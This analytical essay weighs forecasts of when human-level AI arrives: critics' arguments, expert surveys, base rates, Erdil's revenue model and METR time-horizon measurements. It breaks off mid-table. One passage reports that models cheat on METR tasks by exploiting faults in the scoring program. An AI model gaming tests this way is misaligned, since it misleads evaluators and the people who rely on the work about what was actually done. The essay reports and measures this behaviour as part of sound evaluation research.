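In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles for testing AI, defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills across a range of tasks. The definition takes into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had and how different the tasks were from that experience. If two programs play chess equally well, but one needed 100 games to learn and the other needed ten million, the first is far more intelligent by this definition. Because a developer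 can produce skill with enough data, a high score on a familiar kind of test is weak evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense.

If AI companies have to pay to train AI for each field separately, they will automate coding early and many other professions late, which is close to what Tadepalli expects. But most jobs consist mainly of tasks that somebody has done before, so AI that is unintelligent by Chollet's definition could take over a large share of the economy if companies are willing to pay for the training.

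Research is different, because its problems are new by definition. Chollet's gap is therefore a better reason than LeCun's to doubt that SAR is close. But recent models have improved very quickly on the puzzles Chollet designed to expose this gap, which weakens his argument.

Gary Marcus has argued for more than twenty years that neural networks handle familiar cases well but fail unpredictably on unfamiliar ones, because they don't represent general rules. A program that follows the rule for multiplication, by contrast, works just as well on numbers nobody has multiplied before. He favours hybrid systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Over 60% of respondents to the AAAI panel's survey also thought that human-like reasoning would need symbolic methods, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. LeCun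 disagrees and thinks the network should learn any symbols it needs. In his design, the system reasons by searching for the actions that it predicts will best meet its objectives.

In a 2025 essay, Marcus claimed that LLMs that write and run code are already hybrids, and that their success supports his view. This is reasonable, because the code follows exact rules that the network alone doesn't. But by that definition, companies have been selling hybrids for some time, so the need for them is no reason to add decades to a forecast. Only the need for a deeper kind of integration, which nobody has yet built, could justify adding that much time.

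### What the AAAI survey asked

People often cite the same survey as evidence that AGI is far away. It had 475 respondents, 67% in academia and 19% in companies, according to a forum post by Teun van der Weij. Of the respondents, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

The question was about a method, not a date. Someone could answer "very unlikely" because they thought AGI would require one modest addition, such as better memory, and still expect that addition within two years, so Kokotajlo could have agreed with the majority. What counts as scaling up a current approach is also unclear. Reinforcement learning was a small part of training a few years ago and is now a large one, and respondents could reasonably have called that change either scaling or something new.

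The question referred to current AI approaches in general, so the result doesn't show doubt about LLMs specifically. AAAI published the survey in March 2025, before the coding agents that changed several forecasters' minds. Most respondents were academics, who usually can't see unreleased models but have less to gain from optimism.

The report's robotics chapter is more hopeful than the headline figure. According to the chapter, there is no intrinsic obstacle to human-level embodied agents, and researchers might already have some or even most of the building blocks.

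### From a missing ability to a date

The dates these critics have given are earlier than their arguments might suggest:

| Critic | What is missing | Date given for human-level AI or AGI | When stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | A world model for planning | At least ten years away | Before he left Meta in November 2025 |
| Chollet | Efficient learning of new skills | About five years away, or around 2030 | August 2025 |
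| Sutton | Learning from experience | 25% by 2030, 50% by 2040 | Mid-2010s |
| Marcus | Explicit symbols and rules | Not before January 2029 | November 2025 |
| Karpathy | Memory, computer use, other inputs | About 2035 | October 2025 |
| Patel | Learning on the job | 2032, since moved earlier | By early 2026 |

Chollet's, Karpathy's and Patel's dates all fall well before 2040. Chollet halved his estimate from about ten years to about five. Marcus gave only an earliest date, which is compatible with any of the clusters. Sutton's median is 2040, but he made that estimate about a decade ago.

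LeCun's position is the hardest to pin down. Digital Watch's *Human-level AI still a decade away, Meta scientist warns* reports the lower bound in the table, which allows for the mid-2030s. Asked in February 2026 about the arrival of superintelligence, he answered "Possibly not in mine", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026). He presumably meant his lifetime. He was 65, so this could easily mean the 2040s or later, but superintelligence is a higher bar than human-level AI, and "possibly" doesn't give a median date.

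To get from "a new architecture is necessary" to a median of 2040 or later, a forecaster also has to believe that the discovery will take a long time. Suppose that after the discovery, researchers need five years to turn it into human-level AI. That is about the time between the invention of the transformer, the architecture behind today's LLMs, in 2017 and the release of ChatGPT. For human-level AI to arrive after 2039, the discovery must then come after 2034, at least eight years from the start of 2027. If $q$ is the chance that a discovery is necessary, and AI otherwise arrives before 2040, the median falls after 2039 only if

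$$q \times e^{-8/m} \geq 0.5$$

where $m$ is the average wait for the discovery in years, with exponentially distributed waiting times, and $e$ here is the mathematical constant. The smallest value of $m$ that satisfies this is:

| Chance that a discovery is necessary | Average wait needed | Average wait at today's pace if AI doubles the speed of the search |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 44 years | 88 years |
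| 80% | 17 years | 34 years |
| 100% | 12 years | 23 years |

Even someone certain that current methods will fail has to expect an average wait of about 12 years. Someone who is 80% sure has to expect 17 years, or 34 if AI makes the search twice as fast. Such waits would be more plausible if several discoveries had to come one after another.

There is some evidence for a long wait. LeCun wrote in 2022 that working out the problems with his design would probably take many years, and four years later its main successes are with robot arms. FutureSearch expects the first public release from his company, AMI, around May 2028, and gives a world model a 15% chance of beating the leading LLMs on a real benchmark by 2028. LeCun has indicated that AMI may have no product for about five years. AMI has raised just over $1 billion, while LeCun told an audience at Brown University (2026) that investors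 had put hundreds of billions into an industry that depends on LLMs reaching human-level intelligence. If he is right about LLMs, most of the field's money is going to the wrong approach, which would slow the search for a better one. Investors could shift their money within a year or two if progress with LLMs stalled.

It is harder to tell whether AI can help find the abilities it lacks. METR's assessment suggests that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, but mainly research that improves the existing kind of system. A new architecture requires original ideas, and OpenAI's researchers credited people with nearly all the original ideas behind their recent models. In a paper mentioned in the news report on LeCun's interview, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that LLMs can't replace human genius because they can't make creative leaps. If he is right, automating the rest of research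 would not speed up these leaps, which are the slowest step.

But researchers find architectures partly by trying many variations, most of which fail, and the transformer built on several years of work on related ideas. AI that could write, run and analyse a hundred small experiments in the time a person needs for one would speed up this part of the search even if it never had an original idea. It would need only skill at code and mathematics, where LeCun accepts that LLMs are strong, and not a world model of the physical environment.

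Robotics could be an exception, because faster software doesn't shorten the time it takes to collect data from real machines. But JEPA learns mostly from video, which already exists in huge quantities, and needs relatively little data from robots. If LeCun has found the right architecture, scaling it up might therefore go quickly. A date after 2040 is easier to defend for someone who thinks nobody has found the right architecture yet.

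## The case for 2040 or later from surveys, base rates and slow adoption

A forecaster can also arrive at a date after 2040 without thinking that current systems lack anything important. Most published medians that late come from panels and surveys. Some respondents may expect present trends to slow, some may be judging from the history of other technologies, and some may be answering a question that sets a very demanding milestone. The group's median doesn't show which of these reasons matter most.

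### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the results of its AGI questions from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters also gave about 80%, with a median date of 2047 under the same condition. The institute's summary doesn't give the full sample size, but 264 experts and superforecasters had answered both this wave and the first one, in mid-2025.

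The definition of AGI was strict. It required a commercially available system that

- outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation
- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

This is closer to TED-AI than to AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work. A single occupation that AI could not yet do would be enough to delay the milestone. A footnote defines it differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, so panelists may not all have been forecasting the same thing. The question also asked when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The date therefore includes the time a company needs to release the system and the time it takes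 to convince the panelists.

People often quote 2050 as the panel's AGI date, but it applies only if AGI arrives this century. If $F(t)$ is the chance that AGI has arrived by year $t$, given that it arrives before 2100, the overall chance reaches 50% when

$$0.8 \times F(t) = 0.5, \quad \text{so} \quad F(t) = 0.625$$

The unconditional median is therefore the 62.5th percentile of the conditional distribution. The institute published the experts' quartiles, which convert as follows:

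| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The 62.5th percentile is halfway between the 50th and the 75th, so interpolating linearly between their dates gives about 2057. The superforecasters' date would be in the mid-2050s if their curve has a similar shape.

The calculation is only approximate, because 80% and 2050 are medians of two separate sets of answers and may come from different people. Suppose a panel has three members. The first gives AGI a 100% chance of arriving before 2100, with a conditional median of 2050, the second gives 80% and 2035, and the third gives 50% and 2070. The group medians are 80% and 2050. The first panelist's unconditional median is 2050, the second's is a few years after 2035, and the third's is 2100, so the middle one is 2050. If the second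 and third panelists swap dates, the group medians stay the same, but the middle unconditional median is now later than 2070. Without the individual answers, we can't tell where the real panel falls between those extremes.

The panelists also disagree a lot. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. For example, a quarter of the panelists gave at least an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, while another quarter gave 30% or less (*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, 2026).

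Two of the panel's other answers suggest that the typical expert either expects a sharp slowdown or didn't compare the answers with each other. At the start of the survey, the best 80% time horizon on METR's tasks was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, eight months later, and 8 hours in 2030. Claude Mythos Preview had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. These forecasts imply that the time horizon doubles about every seven months until the end of 2026, then about every two and a half to three years. Progress would have to become at least four times slower almost immediately. It isn't clear why the experts would expect that, although the medians could again come from different people. Superforecasters expected 8 hours in 2028, which implies a much smaller slowdown, yet their AGI date was only three years earlier than the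 experts'.

The panel's next wave, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered catastrophes, cybercrime, democratic backsliding and government restrictions on new models, so the spring figures appear to be its latest on AGI timing. They predate METR's assessment of Anthropic by about six months.

### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 but published the results only in 2026, in September according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). It emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses (about 10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' own account of the survey, describes the results in its subtitle as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we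 thought".

The median forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The expected wait therefore fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. When AI Impacts asked about occupations instead of tasks, the median was 2098.

The second question asks when it will be possible to build machines that outperform people in any occupation at a lower cost. Both questions are about feasibility, so slow adoption can't explain the 56-year difference. Since occupations consist of tasks, the date for occupations should be the same or earlier. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why it is so much later. "Every task" may make people think of tests and benchmarks, while "any occupation" makes them think of surgeons and judges.

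The form of the question matters too. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined the raw answers to the 2023 survey. Half of the respondents received a probability and gave a number of years, and the other half received a number of years and gave a probability. For HLMI the median answers were:

| What AI Impacts asked | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 |
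| Years until a 50% chance | 20 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% |

Respondents asked to name a year gave HLMI even odds within 20 years, or by 2043, while those asked for a probability reached even odds only at 40 years, or 2063. The published median combines the two groups. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves' probabilities for each year. Adamczewski used curves that passed exactly through the answers, took the median instead of the mean, and combined the task and occupation questions. His version gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He was quite unsure that taking the median was better than averaging, but the same responses can evidently support headline dates decades apart. He also found wide disagreement,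 with a quarter of respondents giving full automation less than a 1% chance by 2048 and another quarter giving it more than 60%.

It is hard to know how the choice of respondents affects the result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about their field. But Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the places AI Impacts samples from. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. Including too few company researchers would therefore tend to make the survey's date later. Whether it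 would also make the date less accurate depends on whether company researchers know more or have merely persuaded themselves to expect faster progress.

Self-selection can have an even larger effect. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, based on participants in its previous forecasting survey. The median among LEAP's experts is nearly three decades later, for a milestone that is no harder. People who choose to fill in a survey by the group behind *AI 2027* probably had short timelines already.

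The survey's age is a bigger problem for citing 2042 as researchers' current view. They answered before the coding agents that changed many forecasters' minds, and nearly two years before METR's report on Anthropic. If the median had kept moving earlier by about five years per year, as it did between the last two surveys, it would now be around 2032. This is only an illustration, since several well-known forecasters moved to later dates during 2025 before returning to earlier ones.

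A newer but much smaller survey also has a far earlier median. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026. Of these, 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years, which puts the median between about 2029 and 2031. The survey's definition of AGI was easier to meet than LEAP's, since a system only had to match a well-trained human on a wide range of intellectual tasks.

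In the Cybernews survey, 52% of respondents said AGI would need a fundamental discovery, and about 66% thought AGI was already here or would arrive within five years, so at least 18% must have given both answers. A researcher can therefore think a discovery is missing without expecting a long timeline, and the LEAP and AI Impacts medians don't show that most respondents to those surveys think one is missing.

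### Base rates

Superforecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened. They choose a reference class, such as earlier attempts to build AGI or earlier technologies that people expected to transform the economy, and then adjust for what is special about the case. This helps because people tend to overestimate how unusual their own situation is, but the estimate depends on which class the forecaster chooses.

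The simplest version uses Laplace's rule of succession. If researchers have tried for $n$ years without success and we know nothing else, the chance that they also fail in the next $m$ years is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

The start of AI research is usually dated to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. Based on the 70 years of failure since then, AGI has about a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, 15% by the end of 2039 and 50% by 2097. Nearly everyone who studies the question gives earlier dates.

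But calendar years are a poor measure of effort, because the field now does far more work in a year than it did in the 1950s. A similar rule based on effort gives even odds by the time researchers have done as much work again as in the field's whole history. If total effort doubled every five years (an invented figure), that would happen by about 2031. The same kind of reasoning therefore gives a median in the 2090s if one counts years and in the early 2030s if one counts effort. Base rates are a good reason not to be certain of 2027, but they support few conclusions beyond that.

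Superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament gave about a 20% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and about 75% by 2100. By contrast, Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a model that estimates how much computing power transformative AI will need and when developers will have it, gives a 70% chance by 2050 and a median of 2036, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. Those results come from default inputs that extend historical trends, and they don't represent the overall view of Epoch's staff.

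The milestones differ, and there are good reasons to doubt such a model, which can't show whether computing power alone is enough for transformative AI. But the superforecasters made their forecasts just before the release of ChatGPT. Superforecasters on the 2026 panel give a strictly defined AGI about a 40% chance by 2047, roughly double the chance the earlier group gave for a slightly later date, though they may be different people and they answered a different question.

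Scott Alexander gives base rates a smaller role. He puts a 25% chance on AGI arriving after 2045, partly from a general expectation that dramatic things don't happen and partly because the intelligent people who see AI as an ordinary technology may be right. This is a sensible way to use a reference class because it widens the range of dates without setting the median.

### Erdil's multi-decade forecast

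Ege Erdil's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) is one of the most detailed arguments for a late date that doesn't rely on AI lacking some ability. He put his median for the full automation of remote work at about 20 years away, or roughly 2045, with a 30% chance within ten years.

He extends the trend in revenue, which he finds easier to interpret than benchmarks or impressions of intelligence. He doesn't trust those because nobody knows what level would correspond to automating remote work. Jobs that people can do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States and, he estimates, about $20 trillion worldwide. If the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue kept growing at its recent exponential rate, it would reach that figure in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 the growth had been closer to a straight line, which would take centuries. He chose a path in between, on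 which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

Nvidia's revenue was about $150 billion a year at the time, so it needed roughly seven doublings. If the first takes one year, the total depends on how much growth slows:

| Fall in the growth rate per doubling | Time for seven doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 7 years |
| 10% | 10 years |
| 20% | 15 years |
| 30% | 26 years |
| 50% (a straight line) | 127 years |

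Erdil writes that the exact figure isn't crucial, because any slowdown would lead to a multi-decade forecast. But in the table, a 10% fall gives about 2035, and even a 20% fall gives about 2040. His conclusion needs a considerable slowdown, and his best evidence for one is the internet industry, whose revenue doubled about every year in the 1990s and then, after inflation, at most twice more in the next 25 years. This precedent is relevant, but it is a single case, and AI revenue at the leading companies was still growing very quickly in 2026.

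His second argument is about computing power. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic but, by his estimate, only about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at research tasks that involve many steps. He expects the advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on work that human brains evolved to do well. AI that automates all remote work might then need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaces. He estimates a brain at $10^{15}$ operations a second, which for about eight billion people comes to

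$$8 \times 10^{9} \times 10^{15} = 8 \times 10^{24}$$

At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could manage about $4 \times 10^{21}$, roughly 2,000 times less than the total for human brains. He thinks the world could pass that total in about 20 years if chip prices fall and spending is $10 trillion a year.

But most people don't do remote work. If only a tenth of people did, the requirement would be ten times lower and the world would reach it more than three doublings sooner. The estimate for the brain is also very uncertain. And replacing all remote workers takes far more computing power than showing that one AI can do any remote job, so this argument is much more useful for dating widespread automation than for dating the first capable system.

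Erdil disagrees most clearly with forecasters who expect short timelines about whether AI can speed up its own development. He thinks automating an AI researcher's job will be nearly as hard as automating remote work in general, since real research is messy and involves far more than code. He also expects a shortage of experiments and data to limit progress if only the amount of thinking increases. He admitted these arguments weren't very strong. He forecast about a 10% chance that AI progress would become ten times faster for several months at some point in the next decade without much more computing power.

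METR's November estimate of Anthropic's acceleration is far below tenfold, so it doesn't contradict that forecast. It is some evidence against the idea that AI research and remote work will be automated at about the same time, because AI seems to be speeding up AI research while most remote work has changed much less. Erdil doesn't appear to have published a new median since April 2025, so it's hard to say how much the evidence has changed his view. If SAR arrives in 2027, this part of his argument will have been wrong, but he could still be right that progress in other remote work will be slow.

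### Adoption and ability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow adoption in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, getting people to use those products, and reorganising the economy around them. The later steps can take decades even when invention is fast, because they depend on how quickly organisations, laws and habits change.

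Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and working methods around small motors on individual machines. The two expect AI to follow a similar pattern, especially in medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous and users need proof that a system is safe.

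Someone can expect slow adoption of AI and still have a short timeline for its abilities. Astral Codex Ten calls the wait between ability and widespread use the "diffusion gap", and Alexander gives a 25% chance that it is under three years. He estimates that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. If AI follows the same course, its widespread use will be delayed, but the date it gains the ability will not change. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives Erdil's median date for US economic growth above 5% a year as 2055 to 2060. That date also depends on adoption and should not be read as his date for AGI.

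Slow adoption is even less of an obstacle to the milestones in AI research. AC and SAR depend on what a leading AI company can do with its own models. Such a company can give its researchers a new model before anyone else has it, see the results and reorganise its work within weeks. The diffusion gap is probably shorter at these companies than anywhere else in the economy.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a better argument for delays in ability itself. They think developers can learn how to automate some kinds of work only by deploying imperfect systems, seeing where they fail and improving them. Self-driving cars needed years of this, and safety concerns limit how quickly companies can do it. If law or management works the same way, slow adoption would delay TED-AI as well as its economic effects. Slow adoption could also reduce the revenue companies need to build larger data centres.

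Slow adoption matters more if AI has to work in thousands of real offices to learn a profession than if it can learn from records, simulations and a few cooperative firms. Hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots, which gives developers a lot of feedback on short tasks but much less on work whose success becomes clear only after months. Even someone who expects AI to automate AI research soon could reasonably predict a late date for automating that kind of work.

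## Do test results carry over to real work?

Forecasters in the short and middle clusters both extrapolate from tests, mostly of coding, but their assumptions differ. For SAR to arrive in 2027, gains on tests have to carry over to work inside an AI company, which is largely code and experiments. A middle forecast for TED-AI also needs them to carry over, perhaps a few years later, to law, management and other work where nobody can check an answer automatically. Someone who expects 2040 or later because current systems lack an ability must think tests mostly measure skill at the kinds of task developers train on. Erdil's argument from computing power doesn't depend on that assumption, so even strong evidence of carry-over wouldn't refute every long forecast.

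### How METR fits a time horizon

METR first pays skilled programmers to attempt each task, with a bonus for speed or success, and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, according to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of the METR paper of the same name. The mean leaves out people who give up, submit a wrong answer or run past eight hours, so a task that defeats most people can look shorter than it is.

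Each AI model then attempts the same tasks with no time limit, about eight times per task according to Epoch AI's page *METR Time Horizons*. METR fits its logistic curve to each model's results.

The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. The table combines some of those estimates with METR's later ones for two newer models:

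| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
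| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | – |

The choice of tasks considerably affects the measured horizon. On the new set, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%, although the models hadn't changed.

### How fast it grows

METR gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The old task set gave 109 days since 2024. Starting from the 5.3 hours of Opus 4.5 in November 2025, these rates lead to quite different dates:

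| Doubling time | One work week (40 hours) | One work month (167 hours) | One work year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | June 2027 | July 2028 | June 2030 |
| 131 days | December 2026 | September 2027 | December 2028 |
| 89 days | August 2026 | February 2027 | December 2027 |

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If The Information is right that it can finish tasks that take about a week, and if that is a 50% horizon, the doubling time since Opus 4.5 has been about 97 days. This favours the fast end, but the estimate rests on one second-hand figure.

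The fastest growth rates may be overstated. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for AI hardly rises with length. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but another tenfold rise, to 5 hours, is much harder. Frontier models crossed the 2-to-30-minute range in 2023 and 2024, which probably inflated the growth rates that include those years.

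But growth above the flat stretch has also been fast. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling about every 3.7 months. The seven-month doubling time looks too long for recent coding tasks, even after Fithian's correction.

It is less clear whether the acceleration extends beyond coding. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* warns that the three measures on which it found a speed-up are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have deliberately targeted these fields, and a computer can check the answers. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons were growing in other fields too, but they were much shorter for operating a computer through its screen than for coding, and self-driving was improving more slowly.

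### The top of the scale

To measure a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually fails, and the best models of early 2026 usually failed only a few. Of the 228 tasks, 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

The results for the newest models are correspondingly imprecise. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, relays a warning from METR's David Rein that the figure for Opus 4.6 is very noisy. At four months per doubling, the interval from 5 to 66 hours covers about 15 months of progress. Ajeya Cotra, also at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally either.

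Adding longer tasks to the test is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. At 97 days per doubling, models would soon go from 32-hour tasks to 64-hour ones, and METR would need another set.

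Cheating, in which a model gets the score without doing the task, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring program, adds to the uncertainty. In June 2026 METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. The lowest figure is slightly below Opus 4.6's, and the highest is nearly seven work weeks. At four months per doubling, the gap between the lowest and highest figures equals a year and a half of progress.

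A cheated task is a failure for an employer, because the work still needs doing. It is less clear that a forecaster should count it as one, because the model might have solved the task if there had been no shortcut. The low figure is better for judging what GPT-5.6 Sol was worth to a company in June, but it may understate what the model could do.

The longer tasks in METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, should help with the ceiling, but its title still says the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

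### From 50% to 80%

Few employers would hand over a job that fails half the time. How much shorter the 80% horizon is depends on how failures are distributed. If a model had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, as in LeCun's argument about accumulating errors, the ratio of the two horizons would be

$$\frac{t_{80}}{t_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32$$

The measured ratios on METR's original task set are lower. The first two rows come from METR figures that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relays:

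| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |

From o3 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon tripled, while the 80% horizon grew by about a third. If Opus 4.5 had the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, its 50% horizon would imply an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but the measured figure was 27 minutes.

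A ratio this low means that the curve is very flat. Opus 4.5 failed surprisingly often on short tasks, but its success also fell off slowly as tasks got longer. Fitting METR's formula to its two horizons gives a $\beta$ of about 0.58 and the following chances of success:

| Length of task | Constant failure rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99% | 91% |
| 1 hour | 87% | 72% |
| 8 hours | 32% | 43% |
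| 40 hours | 0.3% | 22% |

The low ratio therefore implies that models are less reliable on small jobs but more likely to succeed occasionally on large ones. The 40-hour row may well be wrong, because nearly all of METR's timed tasks are shorter than that. Still, the flat curve suggests that a long task doesn't behave like a series of short ones with independent risks of failure. More likely, models handle some kinds of task well at almost any length and others badly even when they are short.

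A company can work around random failures by running the model more than once. If the attempts are independent and the company can tell good work from bad, at least one of three tries at a task with a 50% success rate will succeed 87.5% of the time. More tries won't help if the model fails the same tasks every time.

The ratio also affects forecast dates. If AC needs an 80% horizon of one work week, it should be expected when the 50% horizon is about three weeks under a constant failure rate, but nearly 11 weeks under Opus 4.5's ratio. If horizons double every four months, the 80% horizon would reach one week about 6 months after the 50% horizon did under a constant failure rate, and about 14 months after under Opus 4.5's ratio.

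In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that there are no data for 95% or 99%. On the fitted curve, Opus 4.5's 95% horizon would be about two minutes. This figure is an extrapolation too, but it supports his complaint that the famous chart doesn't measure reliability.

Two things weaken this objection. First, the 80% horizon has risen. METR put Mythos Preview's at just over three hours on the newer tasks, only months after Opus 4.5. Second, METR's human testers also succeed less often as tasks get longer. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares their curve with the model's and says that the two slopes were basically the same by Claude 4.5. If the slopes match, there may be no length at which humans overtake the model. The absurd number in the title, though, shows the risk of extending such curves far beyond the data.

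### What the tests leave out

METR's critics draw much of their argument from METR's own work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* reviews the ways METR's researchers said their tasks differ from real work. A program scores every task, which limits how open-ended a task can be. Models don't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, they rarely have to economise on a scarce resource, and very few tasks penalise a single mistake. Witkin also thinks METR timed too few people and chose them from too narrow a group. He concludes that the chart is almost no help in predicting whether AI will replace many knowledge workers. That goes too far, because a model that couldn't do self-contained tasks would be unlikely to do better on messy ones.

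Code that passes a test can still be unusable. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, because of poor quality or broken conventions. If the same were true of METR's tasks, a 50% success rate would mean that about 25% of attempts produced usable work.

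Reinforcement learning is one reason to expect this sort of gap, because it is much easier to write a check for whether code runs than for whether a colleague could maintain it. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

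OpenAI's internal figures don't fit this explanation neatly. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded on 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analytical ones between August and October, but on only 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. Yet software is usually easier to check automatically than a memo. Perhaps the communication tasks were shorter, or people judge a memo less strictly than code that has to run on thousands of chips.

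### Assignments inside AI organisations

The best evidence on whether test results carry over comes from organisations that recorded how AI did on their own work. Naam estimates from such records that the 80% horizon is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The horizons inferred from ECI scores, using the rule that each five-point gain doubles the 80% horizon, are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

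Part of that gap comes from whose working time is used to measure task length. METR timed generally skilled programmers who were new to the code, and Naam notes that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's task lengths are based on staff who know the system, as seems likely, a task that OpenAI counts as one hour counts as up to ten hours at METR. That could leave only a three- or fourfold gap to explain.

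The growth rate matters more for timelines, since growth soon overtakes a fixed gap. OpenAI published success rates for two lengths of task in March and October. Taking the geometric middle of each band as its typical length, one can fit METR's formula to each pair:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
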